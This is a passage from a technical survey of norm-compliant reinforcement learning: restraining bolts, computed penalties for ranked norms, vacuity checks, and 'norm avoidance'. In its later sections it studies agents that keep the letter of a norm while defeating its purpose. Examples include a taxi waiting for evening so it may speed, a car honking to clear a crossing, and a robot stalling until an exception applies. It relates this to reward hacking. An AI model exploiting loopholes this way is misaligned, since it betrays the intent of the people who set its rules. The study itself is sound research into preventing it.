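Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The formula contains no transition probabilities, because the agent samples transitions by acting. Norms have to enter through $r$. The agent must therefore break a norm to learn its penalty, so researchers train such agents in simulators.

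### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, took their idea from a Star Wars device that owners fit to droids to restrict their behavior. Their bolt is a separate program with its own sensors and a list of LTLf formulas $\varphi_i$, each with a reward $r_i$. It runs an automaton for each formula, adds $r_i$ to the agent's ordinary reward whenever automaton $i$ is in an accepting state, and gives the agent each automaton's current state. The agent then learns on the combined states $(q_1,\dots,q_m,s)$, as in a product MDP.

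One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It earns a reward for each delivery, but it can't identify guests or remember whom it has served. The restraining bolt can do both, and its formula requires one drink and one snack per guest and no alcohol for minors.

De Giacomo and colleagues offer a proof that the agent can learn the best policy without seeing the facts in the bolt's formulas. One step relies on an unstated assumption that the next facts are independent of the current ones, given the agent's state and the automata's states. This assumption can fail if different guests stand at the same table on different evenings. The automaton registers a beer for a minor only after the robot has served it. Before then, only the bolt's sensors can distinguish a minor from an adult, and the robot never receives their readings. The method works if each guest always stands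 in the same place, because the place then indicates the guest's age.

In De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to clear the bricks in the game Breakout from left to right, and to visit coloured cells on a grid in a set order. The same restraining bolt worked on a Breakout agent that could only move its paddle and on one that could also shoot. Training took between three minutes and an hour. The researchers chose each time limit so that training would always find a compliant policy, so the results provide little evidence of how reliable the method is. They also set the rewards by hand, and describe finding the right scale for them as an important problem outside the scope of their paper.

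### Penalties for violations

In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* replaced rewards for compliance with penalties for violations, partly because an agent rewarded for complying may stall to collect more rewards. Its normative restraining bolt contains violation specifications, formulas that are true exactly when the agent has broken a norm. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose neglect necessarily brings a sanction.

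Let $c$ be the condition that brings a norm into force, $p$ what the norm requires and $d$ its deadline. Neufeld and colleagues cover three types of obligation:

| Obligation | Violation specification | Hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do $p$ at once | $\mathbf{F}(c\wedge\neg p)$ | call a nurse on striking someone |
| Maintain $p$ until $d$ | $\mathbf{F}\big(c\wedge(\neg d\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg p)\big)$ | stay silent from nightfall until morning |
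| Achieve $p$ before $d$ | $\mathbf{F}\big(c\wedge(\neg p\;\mathbf{U}\;d)\big)$ | deliver an order before the deadline |

The second formula is true if $p$ is false at some step and the deadline has not arrived at any earlier step. The third is true if the deadline arrives and $p$ has not held at any earlier step, so medicine that arrives at the deadline step is late. A simple prohibition needs only $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$. The formulas can also refer to the agent's actions, which the original bolt did not allow. This matters for norms like the duty to call a nurse, because they require an action whatever state it leads to.

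A permission works as an exception with a positive reward. If entering the ward has a penalty of 1 and the robot may enter in an emergency, the engineer adds the formula $\mathbf{F}(\textit{ward}\wedge\textit{emergency})$ with a reward of 1, which cancels the penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner had no way to represent explicit permissions.

### Resetting the automata

Every violation specification starts with "eventually", so once it is true, it stays true. After the robot's first step in the ward, the automaton for $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{ward}$ would remain in its final state. The robot would receive the penalty at every later step, even outside the ward, so it would have no reason to leave.

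Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton whenever it is about to enter a final state. Let $q$ be its current state, $q_0$ its initial state, $\sigma$ the facts it reads and $\delta$ its transition rule. The next state is

$$q'=\begin{cases}\delta(q,\sigma) & \text{if } \delta(q,\sigma) \text{ is not final}\\ q_0 & \text{if it is final and } p \text{ was due at once or by a deadline}\\ q & \text{if it is final and the agent had to maintain } p\end{cases}$$

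In the last two cases, the agent receives the penalty. Six steps in the ward now incur six penalties, the same as under Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, but the agent has no extra choice between keeping and suspending the norm. The automaton for a simple prohibition also never leaves its initial state, so it doesn't enlarge the product MDP.

After a missed deadline, the automaton returns to its initial state because the obligation is over. The robot receives one penalty whether the medicine comes a minute late or never. An obligation to maintain something continues after a breach, so its automaton stays in the same state.

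This last rule has a flaw at the moment the norm comes into force. Suppose *nightfall* is true for a single step, and compare two nights:

| At nightfall | Next step | Next step | Morning | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| silent | noise | noise | silent | 2 |
| noise | noise | noise | silent | 1 |

On the first night, the automaton records at nightfall that the norm is in force, and each later noise incurs a penalty. On the second night, the violation happens while the automaton is still in its initial state, so the reset leaves it there and noises during the rest of the night incur no penalty. An engineer can avoid this by using a condition that stays true all night.

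### The merchant with penalties set by hand

Neufeld and colleagues tested the restraining bolt on a merchant agent that must cross a map with dangerous areas. The merchant earns rewards for collecting wood and ore and unloading them at the market. Without norms, it takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits along the way. Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

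In the first set, the merchant received a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to give up its goods when attacked. The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it surrendered its goods, and it then avoided a second one. Without the resets, it would have entered the second area too, because it would have received the penalty either way. In the second set, extracting wood had a penalty of 100 unless the merchant was carrying none, and it extracted wood exactly once. In the third, missing a sunset deadline at the market had a penalty of 50, and the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route.

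These are the right choices, and they include following a contrary-to-duty obligation. But the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. With several conflicting norms, an engineer would have to keep adjusting the penalties until the agent's behaviour matched the intended ranking.

### One objective for each norm

In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced the trial and error with an algorithm in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning.) The engineer supplies only the violation specifications and their ranking, and the algorithm computes the penalties. They call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

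Each norm becomes a separate objective. The value $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ of policy $\pi$ for norm $i$ is the negative of the expected discounted number of violations from state $s$ onwards.

The agent's ordinary reward, such as the merchant's income, is one more objective, $V_R$. With a penalty $r_i$ for each norm, the learner maximises

$$\vec w\cdot\vec V^{\pi}=V_R^{\pi}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,V_i^{\pi}$$

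Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms, a single policy can minimise the violations of every norm. They call such a policy maximally compliant. When norms conflict, there may be no such policy, and the strict ranking determines which norms take priority. They prove that there is always at least one optimal policy under this ranking.

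### Computing the penalties

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies. The algorithm first finds every policy in it that is optimal for some choice of weights, a subset known as the convex hull:

$$CH(\Pi)=\{\pi\in\Pi\;:\;\exists\,\vec w\ \ \forall\pi'\in\Pi\quad \vec w\cdot\vec V^{\pi}\ge\vec w\cdot\vec V^{\pi'}\}$$

It fixes the weight of the ordinary reward at 1 and considers only positive penalties, which leaves a smaller set $P$. The method, convex hull value iteration, comes from Barrett and Narayanan (2008). For each state, it stores a set of value vectors, each with one entry per objective, instead of the single number stored in ordinary value iteration. It discards vectors that are not the best for any weights.

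The algorithm then picks the policy $\pi^*$ that the ranking requires and solves a linear programme for the smallest penalties that make it optimal:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & r_1+\dots+r_N\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \vec w\cdot\vec V^{\pi^*}(s)\ \ge\ \vec w\cdot\vec V^{\pi}(s)+\epsilon\quad\text{for all }\pi\in P\setminus\{\pi^*\}\text{ and all states } s\\ & r_i>0\end{aligned}$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ prevents ties. Finally, the agent learns by Q-learning with these penalties.

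Here is a simplified merchant with invented incomes and no discounting. Reaching the market on time ranks above avoiding dangerous areas.

| Course | Income | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross one dangerous area | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross two dangerous areas | 100 | 0 | 2 |

The ranking requires the merchant to cross one area. Let $r_1$ be the penalty for missing the deadline and $r_2$ the penalty for entering a dangerous area. Crossing one area has to beat crossing two:

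$$40-r_2>100-2r_2,\quad\text{so } r_2>60$$

It also has to beat staying at home:

$$40-r_2>-r_1,\quad\text{so } r_1>r_2-40$$

The smallest penalties are just above 60 for a dangerous area and just above 20 for the deadline. The deadline gets the smaller penalty even though it is the more important norm, because income already gives the merchant a reason to go to the market.

### What the guarantee covers

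Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties follows the ranking. The guarantee requires a strict order of the norms, although they say the method can handle some partial orders. The agent must also finish learning, since a partly trained agent may still break a norm for no reason. Large enough penalties exist for the same reason as in planning with ranked objectives.

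To save time, their program imposes the constraints only at the starting state, so the guarantee covers runs that begin there. If someone moves the merchant to a part of the map its policy never visits, the penalties may no longer enforce the ranking.

Changing the map or the income can also invalidate the penalties. If the market closes, the simplified merchant earns nothing but still has to arrive on time. Crossing one area now has a total value of −60 and staying at home has −20, so the merchant stays at home and breaks the higher-ranked norm. Setting $r_1$ to 1,000 would prevent this and still satisfy both constraints on the original map. The linear programme doesn't produce such a penalty because it minimises the sum, so the smallest penalties are a poor choice for an engineer who expects conditions to change.

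### Crossing one dangerous area to meet a deadline

The actual merchant experiment has the same structure. The most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid dangerous areas:

$$\varphi_1=\mathbf{F}\big(\textit{home}\wedge(\neg\textit{market}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{sundown})\big),\qquad \varphi_2=\mathbf{F}\,\textit{danger}$$

Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the second norm, it circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it entered the first dangerous area, avoided the second and reached the market on time, although going through the second would have brought in more resources. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by two of the researchers, explains that the merchant would otherwise have been stuck at the start of the map.

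The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for a step in a dangerous area. As in the simplified example, the higher-ranked norm, here the deadline, has the smaller penalty, so reading the penalties as measures of importance would reverse the ranking.

The researchers also repeated two of the 2024 tests with computed penalties:

| Norm | Set by hand, 2024 | Computed, 2025 |
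| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid dangerous areas | 5 | 2.9 |
| Give up goods when attacked | 120 | 67.7 |
| Do not extract wood | 100 | 88.1 |

The merchant again surrendered its goods in the area it had to cross and avoided the next one. The order of those two norms made no difference.

### Switching norms on and off

The agent learns a separate function $Q_i$ for each norm, so it can drop a norm without training again. At step $t$ it chooses the action with the highest value of

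$$Q_R(s,a)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i(t)\,r_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is 1 if norm $i$ is in force and 0 if it isn't. The engineer may have to solve the linear programme again, but can reuse the convex hull. In the test, permission to extract wood when carrying none came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban.

Each $Q_i$ predicts what happens if the agent takes one action and then follows its old policy. This made the test easier, because extracting wood is a single action, after which the merchant can go to the market as before. Suppose instead that the hospital suspends the ward norm for an evening, and the fastest route crosses six cells of the ward. The robot's old policy is to turn back once in the first cell. Under the stored values, entering the ward is therefore a pointless detour, and the robot keeps out even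 though it may now go through. Solving the linear programme again changes the penalties but not these predictions, so the robot would need more training.

### The computing cost

Computing the penalties for the deadline and the ban on dangerous areas took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and used up to 256 GB of memory, which is a lot for two norms on a small grid. The other computations ran on a laptop with 16 GB.

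The cost comes from the number of policies that might be optimal for some weights. With $|A|$ actions, $|S|$ states and $n_i$ states in the automaton of norm $i$, the hull can contain up to

$$|A|^{\,|S|\,n_1 n_2\cdots n_N}$$

policies. A product with only 20 states and four actions already has about 1.1 trillion. The program can leave out states that the agent never reaches, but Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is steep.

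The method is presented as suitable for agents that have no model of their environment, but convex hull value iteration needs the transition probabilities. It also computes the values of the required policy before the agent begins to learn, so someone who can run it could have the agent follow that policy without training. The algorithm is still useful for checking penalties on a small map, but it doesn't give a learning agent the right penalties for an unknown environment.

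Training also has a limit, because tabular Q-learning stores a separate number for every state-action pair. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the table with a neural network.

### Choosing actions by ranked values

An agent can also enforce a ranking without penalties, by learning violations and rewards separately and comparing actions by violations first. Neufeld had tried this in 2022 in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, where a theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid an action. The agent learns one function for violations, $Q_V$, whose values are zero or negative, and another for its ordinary task, $Q_R$. It keeps the actions with the highest $Q_V$ and then picks the one among them with the highest $Q_R$.

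The size of the penalty for a violation does not matter here, because doubling it doubles every $Q_V$ and leaves their order unchanged. For comparison, Neufeld also trained an agent on a weighted sum of the two functions, but choosing the weight raises the same problem as choosing the size of the penalty.

The test was a small version of Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 points, but the norms forbid it. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

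| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ranked values | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Weighted sum | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| No norms in training, forbidden actions blocked | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Ranked values, forbidden actions blocked | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Both methods learned the same policy, under which Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Most of these violations were avoidable, because blocking forbidden actions during play almost eliminated them. With blocking alone, Pac-Man played badly because it had not learned to plan around the ban.

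The methods performed differently in a larger maze with two ghosts. The maze had too many states to list their values in a table, so the agents estimated values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The agent with ranked values stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate the norm. The agent with a weighted sum won 91.9% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game, compared with 1.669 for an agent without norms.

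The 2022 method also handles conflicts between norms less well than the later bolts. If a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, breaking the weaker one counts as full compliance. That is reasonable for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. But an agent that carelessly brings about such a conflict also gets no penalty, so it has no reason to avoid the situation in future. In a contrary-to-duty case, the method can give the same penalty whether or not the agent makes amends.

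### The taxi that counts violations separately

Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, also keeps violations separate from rewards. Programs that represent interested parties, such as the taxi company and the police, first exchange arguments about whether a norm applies. If the norm applies and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a signal of −1, which it uses to learn $Q_V$.

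Alcaraz argues against subtracting a penalty from the reward because, if rewards are unlimited, some reward will always be large enough to outweigh it. Setting the reward to zero after a violation would be worse, since it would help an agent whose reward was negative and would not penalize a second violation. The argument against subtracting a penalty does not apply where rewards have a known limit, because a large enough penalty then exists. But a learning agent may not know the limit, and finding a sufficient penalty can take a lot of computation, as it did for the ordered bolts.

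The taxi drives on a grid of 100 cells, picks up a passenger and takes them to a building. It must not drive on the pavement, exceed the speed limit or stop on the road, with some exceptions. The experiments compare strict ranking with a version that has a tolerance $\delta$. Like the agent of Skalse and colleagues, the tolerant agent keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within $\delta$ of the best and picks the one with the highest $Q_R$. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first action, while the tolerant agent with $\delta=0.3$ takes the second.

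Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor:

| Version | What is different | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi-A | basic task | reward of 77 out of a possible 79, no violations |
| Taxi-B | no charge for time before the pick-up, and a bonus for it | the best possible reward, 140.5, no violations |
| Taxi-C | a person sometimes cancels the exception to the speed limit | the agent obeys the change |
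| Taxi-D | a short cut over one pavement cell | the strict agent keeps to the road; the tolerant one takes the short cut |

In Taxi-A, the taxi lost two points because a rule kept it from stopping for its passenger until morning ended, and it could not predict exactly when that would be.

In Taxi-D, the tolerance was 1 and the agent committed one violation. But the tolerance applies separately at each step, so the same agent could commit several violations on a map with more shortcuts.

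The taxi's ten minutes is far less than the 2.5 hours the ordered bolt needed, but the taxi solves an easier problem. It ranks the norms as a group above its reward and counts every violation equally, so it would trade one pavement violation for one speeding violation. Alcaraz suggests learning a separate value for each norm and comparing them in order, which would need neither penalties nor a convex hull. The experiments do not test this, and the stationary Pac-Man suggests that small errors in the top norm's values could then override everything ranked below it.

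The perfect score in Taxi-B also deserves scrutiny, because the taxi achieved it by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed.

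## Agents that satisfy norms by avoiding their conditions, 2024 to 2026

The taxi that waited for evening broke no rule. Many norms apply only under some condition. An agent can satisfy such a norm by doing what it requires, or by making sure that the condition is false. AIhub gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if a pedestrian is at a crossing:

$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{pedestrian}\rightarrow\textit{stop})$$

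In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the formula holds at every step when nobody is at the crossing, whatever the car does. A car that never meets a pedestrian satisfies the norm without stopping, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

Avoiding a norm's condition is harmless for a car on a motorway, but it matters when the agent can influence the condition and gains by doing so, for example by honking until pedestrians step back from the kerb.

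### Vacuity in program verification

Engineers who check computer systems against temporal formulas encountered vacuous satisfaction much earlier. They use a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. If a run breaks the formula, the model checker shows that run to the engineer. If none did, most model checkers of the early 2000s gave no further evidence, so the engineer could not tell whether the system was correct or had satisfied the formula only vacuously. For example, a system vacuously satisfies "every request is eventually followed by a grant" if nobody ever sends a request.

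Beer and colleagues developed a method to detect such cases for a limited class of formulas. It also looks for an "interesting witness", which here is a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request. Kupferman and Vardi generalised the method in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), and made the test stricter by checking whether every part of the formula affects its truth in the system.

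In the car example, replacing *stop* with a statement that is always false turns the formula into $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{pedestrian}$. If the car's runs still satisfy this formula, whether the car stopped made no difference, and it satisfied the original norm vacuously.

A yes-or-no test of whether a norm's condition can still occur is too crude for an MDP. Suppose a car would meet a pedestrian at a crossing on 30% of its drives, but it learns a policy that cuts this to 1%. The car passes the test because it still meets a pedestrian on some drives. An engineer could instead compare the probability that the condition ever becomes true under the learned policy with the probability under the policy the agent would follow without the norm. A large drop would show that the norm makes the agent avoid the condition, but not whether avoiding it is bad.

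Many such warnings would probably be false alarms. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity in a real system a problem.

### Controllers that make their assumptions false

Vacuous satisfaction is a bigger problem when a program designs the controller. In reactive synthesis, an engineer supplies assumptions about the environment and a set of guarantees that the system must meet. The program then searches for a controller that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". A controller can satisfy this requirement by making an assumption false.

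Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, demonstrate this with two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. This is required only under the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two corners, and so always moves out of the way eventually. The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that sends its robot into the lower left corner and leaves it there forever. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the controller is formally correct, even though its robot doesn't keep visiting the two corners it was assigned.

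This also happens outside simulations. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped permanently. The engineers traced the fault by having their tool label every transition of the 80-state controller with the part of the specification that explained it, and then changed the specification.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the controller must always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the set of infinite runs that the controller allows, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of runs that satisfy the assumptions, and $\mathrm{pfx}$ the set of all finite beginnings of runs. The requirement is

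$$\mathrm{pfx}(\mathcal{L})=\mathrm{pfx}(\mathcal{L}\cap\mathcal{A})$$

Every finite beginning of a run must have some continuation in which the assumptions hold. Under this requirement, the robot in the maze must let the other one pass, and both can keep visiting their corners forever. The new algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of states, as in the usual method.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that this requirement depends on what else could have happened, not just on a single run, so an engineer cannot add it as another LTL formula. Avoiding a norm is similar, because a record of a tram that left late and then sped does not show whether it could have left on time.

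### Paying an agent to comply

When a conditional norm does not apply, the original restraining bolt still rewards the agent for compliance at every step. Neufeld and colleagues observed in 2024 that their agents prolonged their runs to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles. They give an example in which no size of reward produces the right behaviour.

A merchant is in a dangerous area, and on its way to the market it will pass a rock and a tree. It earns 50 for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. The norm forbids extracting wood, and the merchant receives $r$ at every step when it does not break the norm. It has three main options:

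- **Obey.** It extracts ore after two steps, leaves the tree alone and unloads the ore after ten.
- **Ignore the norm.** It also extracts wood after four steps, which costs it one reward of $r$, and unloads both resources.
- **Stall.** It keeps trying to escape from the bandits, which never works. After 15 attempts the run ends with a penalty of 50.

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the values of these policies are

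$$V_{\text{obey}}=50\gamma^2+100\gamma^{10}+r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i$$

$$V_{\text{ignore}}=50\gamma^2+50\gamma^4+200\gamma^{10}+r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i-r\gamma^4$$

$$V_{\text{stall}}=r\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i-50\gamma^{15}$$

At the common setting of $\gamma=0.9$, they come to:

| Policy | Value | $r=50$ | $r=70$ | $r=90$ | $r=110$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey | $75.37+6.513r$ | 401.0 | 531.3 | 661.6 | 791.8 |
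| Ignore the norm | $143.04+5.857r$ | 435.9 | 553.0 | 670.2 | 787.3 |
| Stall | $-10.29+7.941r$ | 386.8 | 545.6 | 704.4 | 863.2 |

Obeying is better than ignoring the norm only if $r$ is above 103.14, and better than stalling only if $r$ is below 59.99, so no reward makes obeying the best choice. The merchant ignores the norm if $r$ is below about 73.6 and stalls if $r$ is higher.

This counterexample does not show that rewards for compliance always fail, and it depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.8$, any reward between about 76.2 and 123.3 would make the merchant obey, because the extra rewards for stalling come late and count for less. Neufeld and colleagues anticipate the suggestion of changing the discount factor and reply that the engineer may already have tuned it to the agent's main task.

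### What penalties cure

Penalising the merchant by $r$ for a violation is equivalent to rewarding it with $r$ for every compliant step and then deducting $r$ at every step. If all runs had the same length, the total deduction would be the same for every policy and would not affect the choice. But stalling lasts 15 steps and the other policies last ten, so the deduction removes exactly what the merchant gained by stalling.

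The values become 75.37 for obeying, $143.04-0.656r$ for ignoring the norm and $-10.29$ for stalling. Any penalty $r$ above 103.14, however large, now makes the merchant obey.

Penalties can create the opposite incentive when violations are unavoidable. A cleaning robot penalized for every step in a dirty house would gain by breaking down, if that ended the run.

They also leave the agent free to manipulate the norm's condition, so the car that scares pedestrians away from the crossing receives no penalty. Exceptions are especially easy to exploit. For example, Neufeld and colleagues' merchant may extract wood only when it is carrying none. It could throw away its wood to extract more, but the game happens to penalise unloading anywhere except the market.

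The hospital robot might have no such deterrent. Suppose it may cross the quiet ward when an order is urgent, and an order becomes urgent if the robot waits long enough, while there is still time to deliver it. The exception then cancels the ward penalty:

| Plan | Ward penalty after exceptions | Expected collision penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave now through the ward | 6 | 0.05 | 6.05 |
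| Leave now by the crowded corridor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait until the order is urgent, then cross the ward | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The robot waits. It disturbs the patients just as much as if it had left at once, but the exception now excuses it.

### Norm avoidance

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this behaviour norm avoidance. The agent follows a norm's formal rules but uses loopholes to get around its purpose. Alcaraz had noticed the problem while testing the architecture behind the taxi, and his 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives a preliminary definition and several countermeasures.

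People also seek out situations in which a rule permits what they want to do. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose, partly because owning a dog gave people a permitted reason to go outside. In a version of Pac-Man discussed in the thesis, the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when the player is next to an orange ghost. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has an incentive to seek out orange ones.

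Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a reward that only approximates what its designer wants. The thesis treats them as separate problems that can occur together. An agent that avoids a norm may still do its main task well, but in a way its designer didn't expect.

Alcaraz distinguishes between failing to comply with a norm and violating it. A norm is "defeated" when an exception makes it inapplicable. The function $C$ is $-1$ if the agent does not do what the norm requires, and $D$ is $-1$ if an exception applies. Otherwise they are 0. The value for a violation is

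$$V=\min(0,\;C-D)$$

| Does the agent comply? | Does an exception apply? | $C$ | $D$ | $V$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| no | no | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| no | yes | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Norm avoidance is a subset of the last row, where the agent does not comply but an exception prevents this from being a violation. The definition accepts two excuses:

1. An external cause brought about the exception, and the agent has no compliant path to its goal.
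2. The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant path would have prevented it.

As printed, the definition counts a step as norm avoidance if at least one of these conditions fails. That would include cases the thesis accepts, such as driving on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the only road. The examples make sense if a step counts as norm avoidance only when both conditions fail.

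The waiting taxi has neither excuse. Evening arrived without its help, but the taxi could have reached its destination at a legal speed.

### Learning who caused the exception

To apply the definition, an agent needs to know whether it brought about the exception itself. It learns a function $Q_D(s,a,n)$ that predicts whether norm $n$ will be defeated after action $a$ in state $s$. The values lie between $-1$ and 0, and higher values mean that an exception is less likely. The agent is responsible if another available action $x$ would have been better in this respect:

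$$\exists x\in A(s):\quad Q_D(s,x,n)>Q_D(s,a,n)$$

Ordinary Q-learning would add up the signal $D$ at every step while the exception lasts. A longer route would then seem to make the agent more responsible, even if the exception began in the same way. The update rule therefore keeps the worst signal on the path instead of the sum:

$$Q_D(s,a,n)\leftarrow Q_D(s,a,n)+\alpha\Big[\min\big(D,\;\max_{a'}Q_D(s',a',n)\big)-Q_D(s,a,n)\Big]$$

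The agent also has to remember that it was responsible, because it may exploit the exception much later.

Alcaraz proposes three agents that compare actions by ranked values, as the taxi did:

| Agent | Ranking, most important first |
| --- | --- |
| Lex | violations; non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused; reward |
| Lex-C | violations; non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused; goals reached; all non-compliance; reward |
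| Lex-O | the same as Lex-C, but the second item overlooks exceptions caused while pursuing a legitimate goal |

For Lex-O, a goal is legitimate in this sense if the agent took the best path towards it, minimised violations, and expected to comply on that path with every norm whose exception it caused. The agent also stores this in memory. Lex needs the least preparation, because an engineer must specify which states count as goals for the other two.

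### Six small test cases

Alcaraz tested the agents in six small worlds, which differ in whether the agent caused the exception, whether it has a fully compliant route to its goal, and whether causing the exception also serves a second goal. These three factors have eight combinations, but two are impossible because an agent that did not cause the exception can't have caused it for a second goal.

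| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. An obstacle blocks a car's only road | Use the pavement | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer detour | Take the detour | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
| 3. An agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | Take the optimal amount and buy none | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
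| 4. As in case 3, but taking less lets the agent share energy with neighbours | Share energy, then buy some | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 5. A tram may speed if it is late, and gains passengers by waiting | Leave on time | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 6. As in case 5, but the stop is busy and serving more passengers is a second goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

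Lex fails the second case because it did not put the obstacle there, so driving on the pavement is neither a violation nor non-compliance for which it is responsible. It therefore chooses the route with the higher reward. Lex-C takes the detour because it prefers the most compliant route that reaches its goal.

In the fourth case, Lex and Lex-C share energy with the neighbours but do not buy any afterwards, because sharing made them responsible for the exception. Lex-O buys energy because sharing served a goal of its own. Alcaraz considers Lex-O's decision correct, but suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees.

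When an agent was indifferent between several paths, Alcaraz recorded the worst one, which made the test stricter. But each world has only a few states, each action has only one possible result, and the cases follow the distinctions in the definition. Lex-O's perfect score therefore shows that its ranking implements the definition in these cases, but gives little evidence about whether the agent would recognise avoidance in a city or a hospital.

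The agent that considers only rewards is also a weak comparison, because in cases 3, 4 and 6 it violates the norm without using an exception. A better comparison would be an agent like the taxi, which treats violations as more important than rewards and has no protection against avoidance.

### Taking another road

The pedestrian crossing shows how hard it is to separate exploitation from sensible behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian is about to cross as the driverless car approaches. The car can stop, take another road, slow down early so that the pedestrian has crossed before it arrives, or honk until the pedestrian steps back. If *pedestrian* is true only when somebody is at the crossing as the car reaches it, all four options satisfy $\mathbf{G}(\textit{pedestrian}\rightarrow\textit{stop})$, although only honking defeats the norm's purpose.

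Alcaraz's definition can handle some of this if one rewrites the norm as a duty to stop at every crossing, except empty ones. Taking another road is then fine, because the car never drives through a crossing without stopping. Honking to clear the crossing is avoidance, because the car caused the exception and could have stopped instead.

However, under the definition, the car that slows down early is also at fault, because it helped to empty the crossing and then drove through when it could have stopped. Even a car that drives through a crossing that was empty all along is at fault, since it could have complied by stopping there and still reached its destination.

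Exceptions to norms exist for different reasons. Nobody needs protection at an empty crossing, so stopping there is pointless. When a car drives on the pavement to let a fire engine pass, people on the pavement still need protection, but the need to let the fire engine through outweighs the norm. An agent has reason to prefer a compliant alternative only in the second case. Alcaraz acknowledges that distinguishing exceptions from outweighed duties is hard to do computationally without more expert knowledge.

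An engineer could also measure the norm's purpose directly, for instance by penalizing the agent for every second a pedestrian has to wait. The penalty would then apply to honking but not to slowing down early. But this requires knowing the purpose well enough to write it down, and an agent may find loopholes in that measure too.

Another check is to delete the exception that permits speeding and compute the policy again. If the tram still waits at the busy stop, there is an independent reason for the wait. If it now leaves on time, it was waiting because of the exception. The result is less clear when the exception explains only part of the wait, such as when the tram would wait one minute without it and three with it.

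Alcaraz argues that machines should meet a stricter standard than people. People have a right to adopt a dog, even if only to get outside, and a law against it would also stop dog lovers. Artificial agents have no such rights, he argues, so they should behave ideally and not just permissibly.

### Running down the battery

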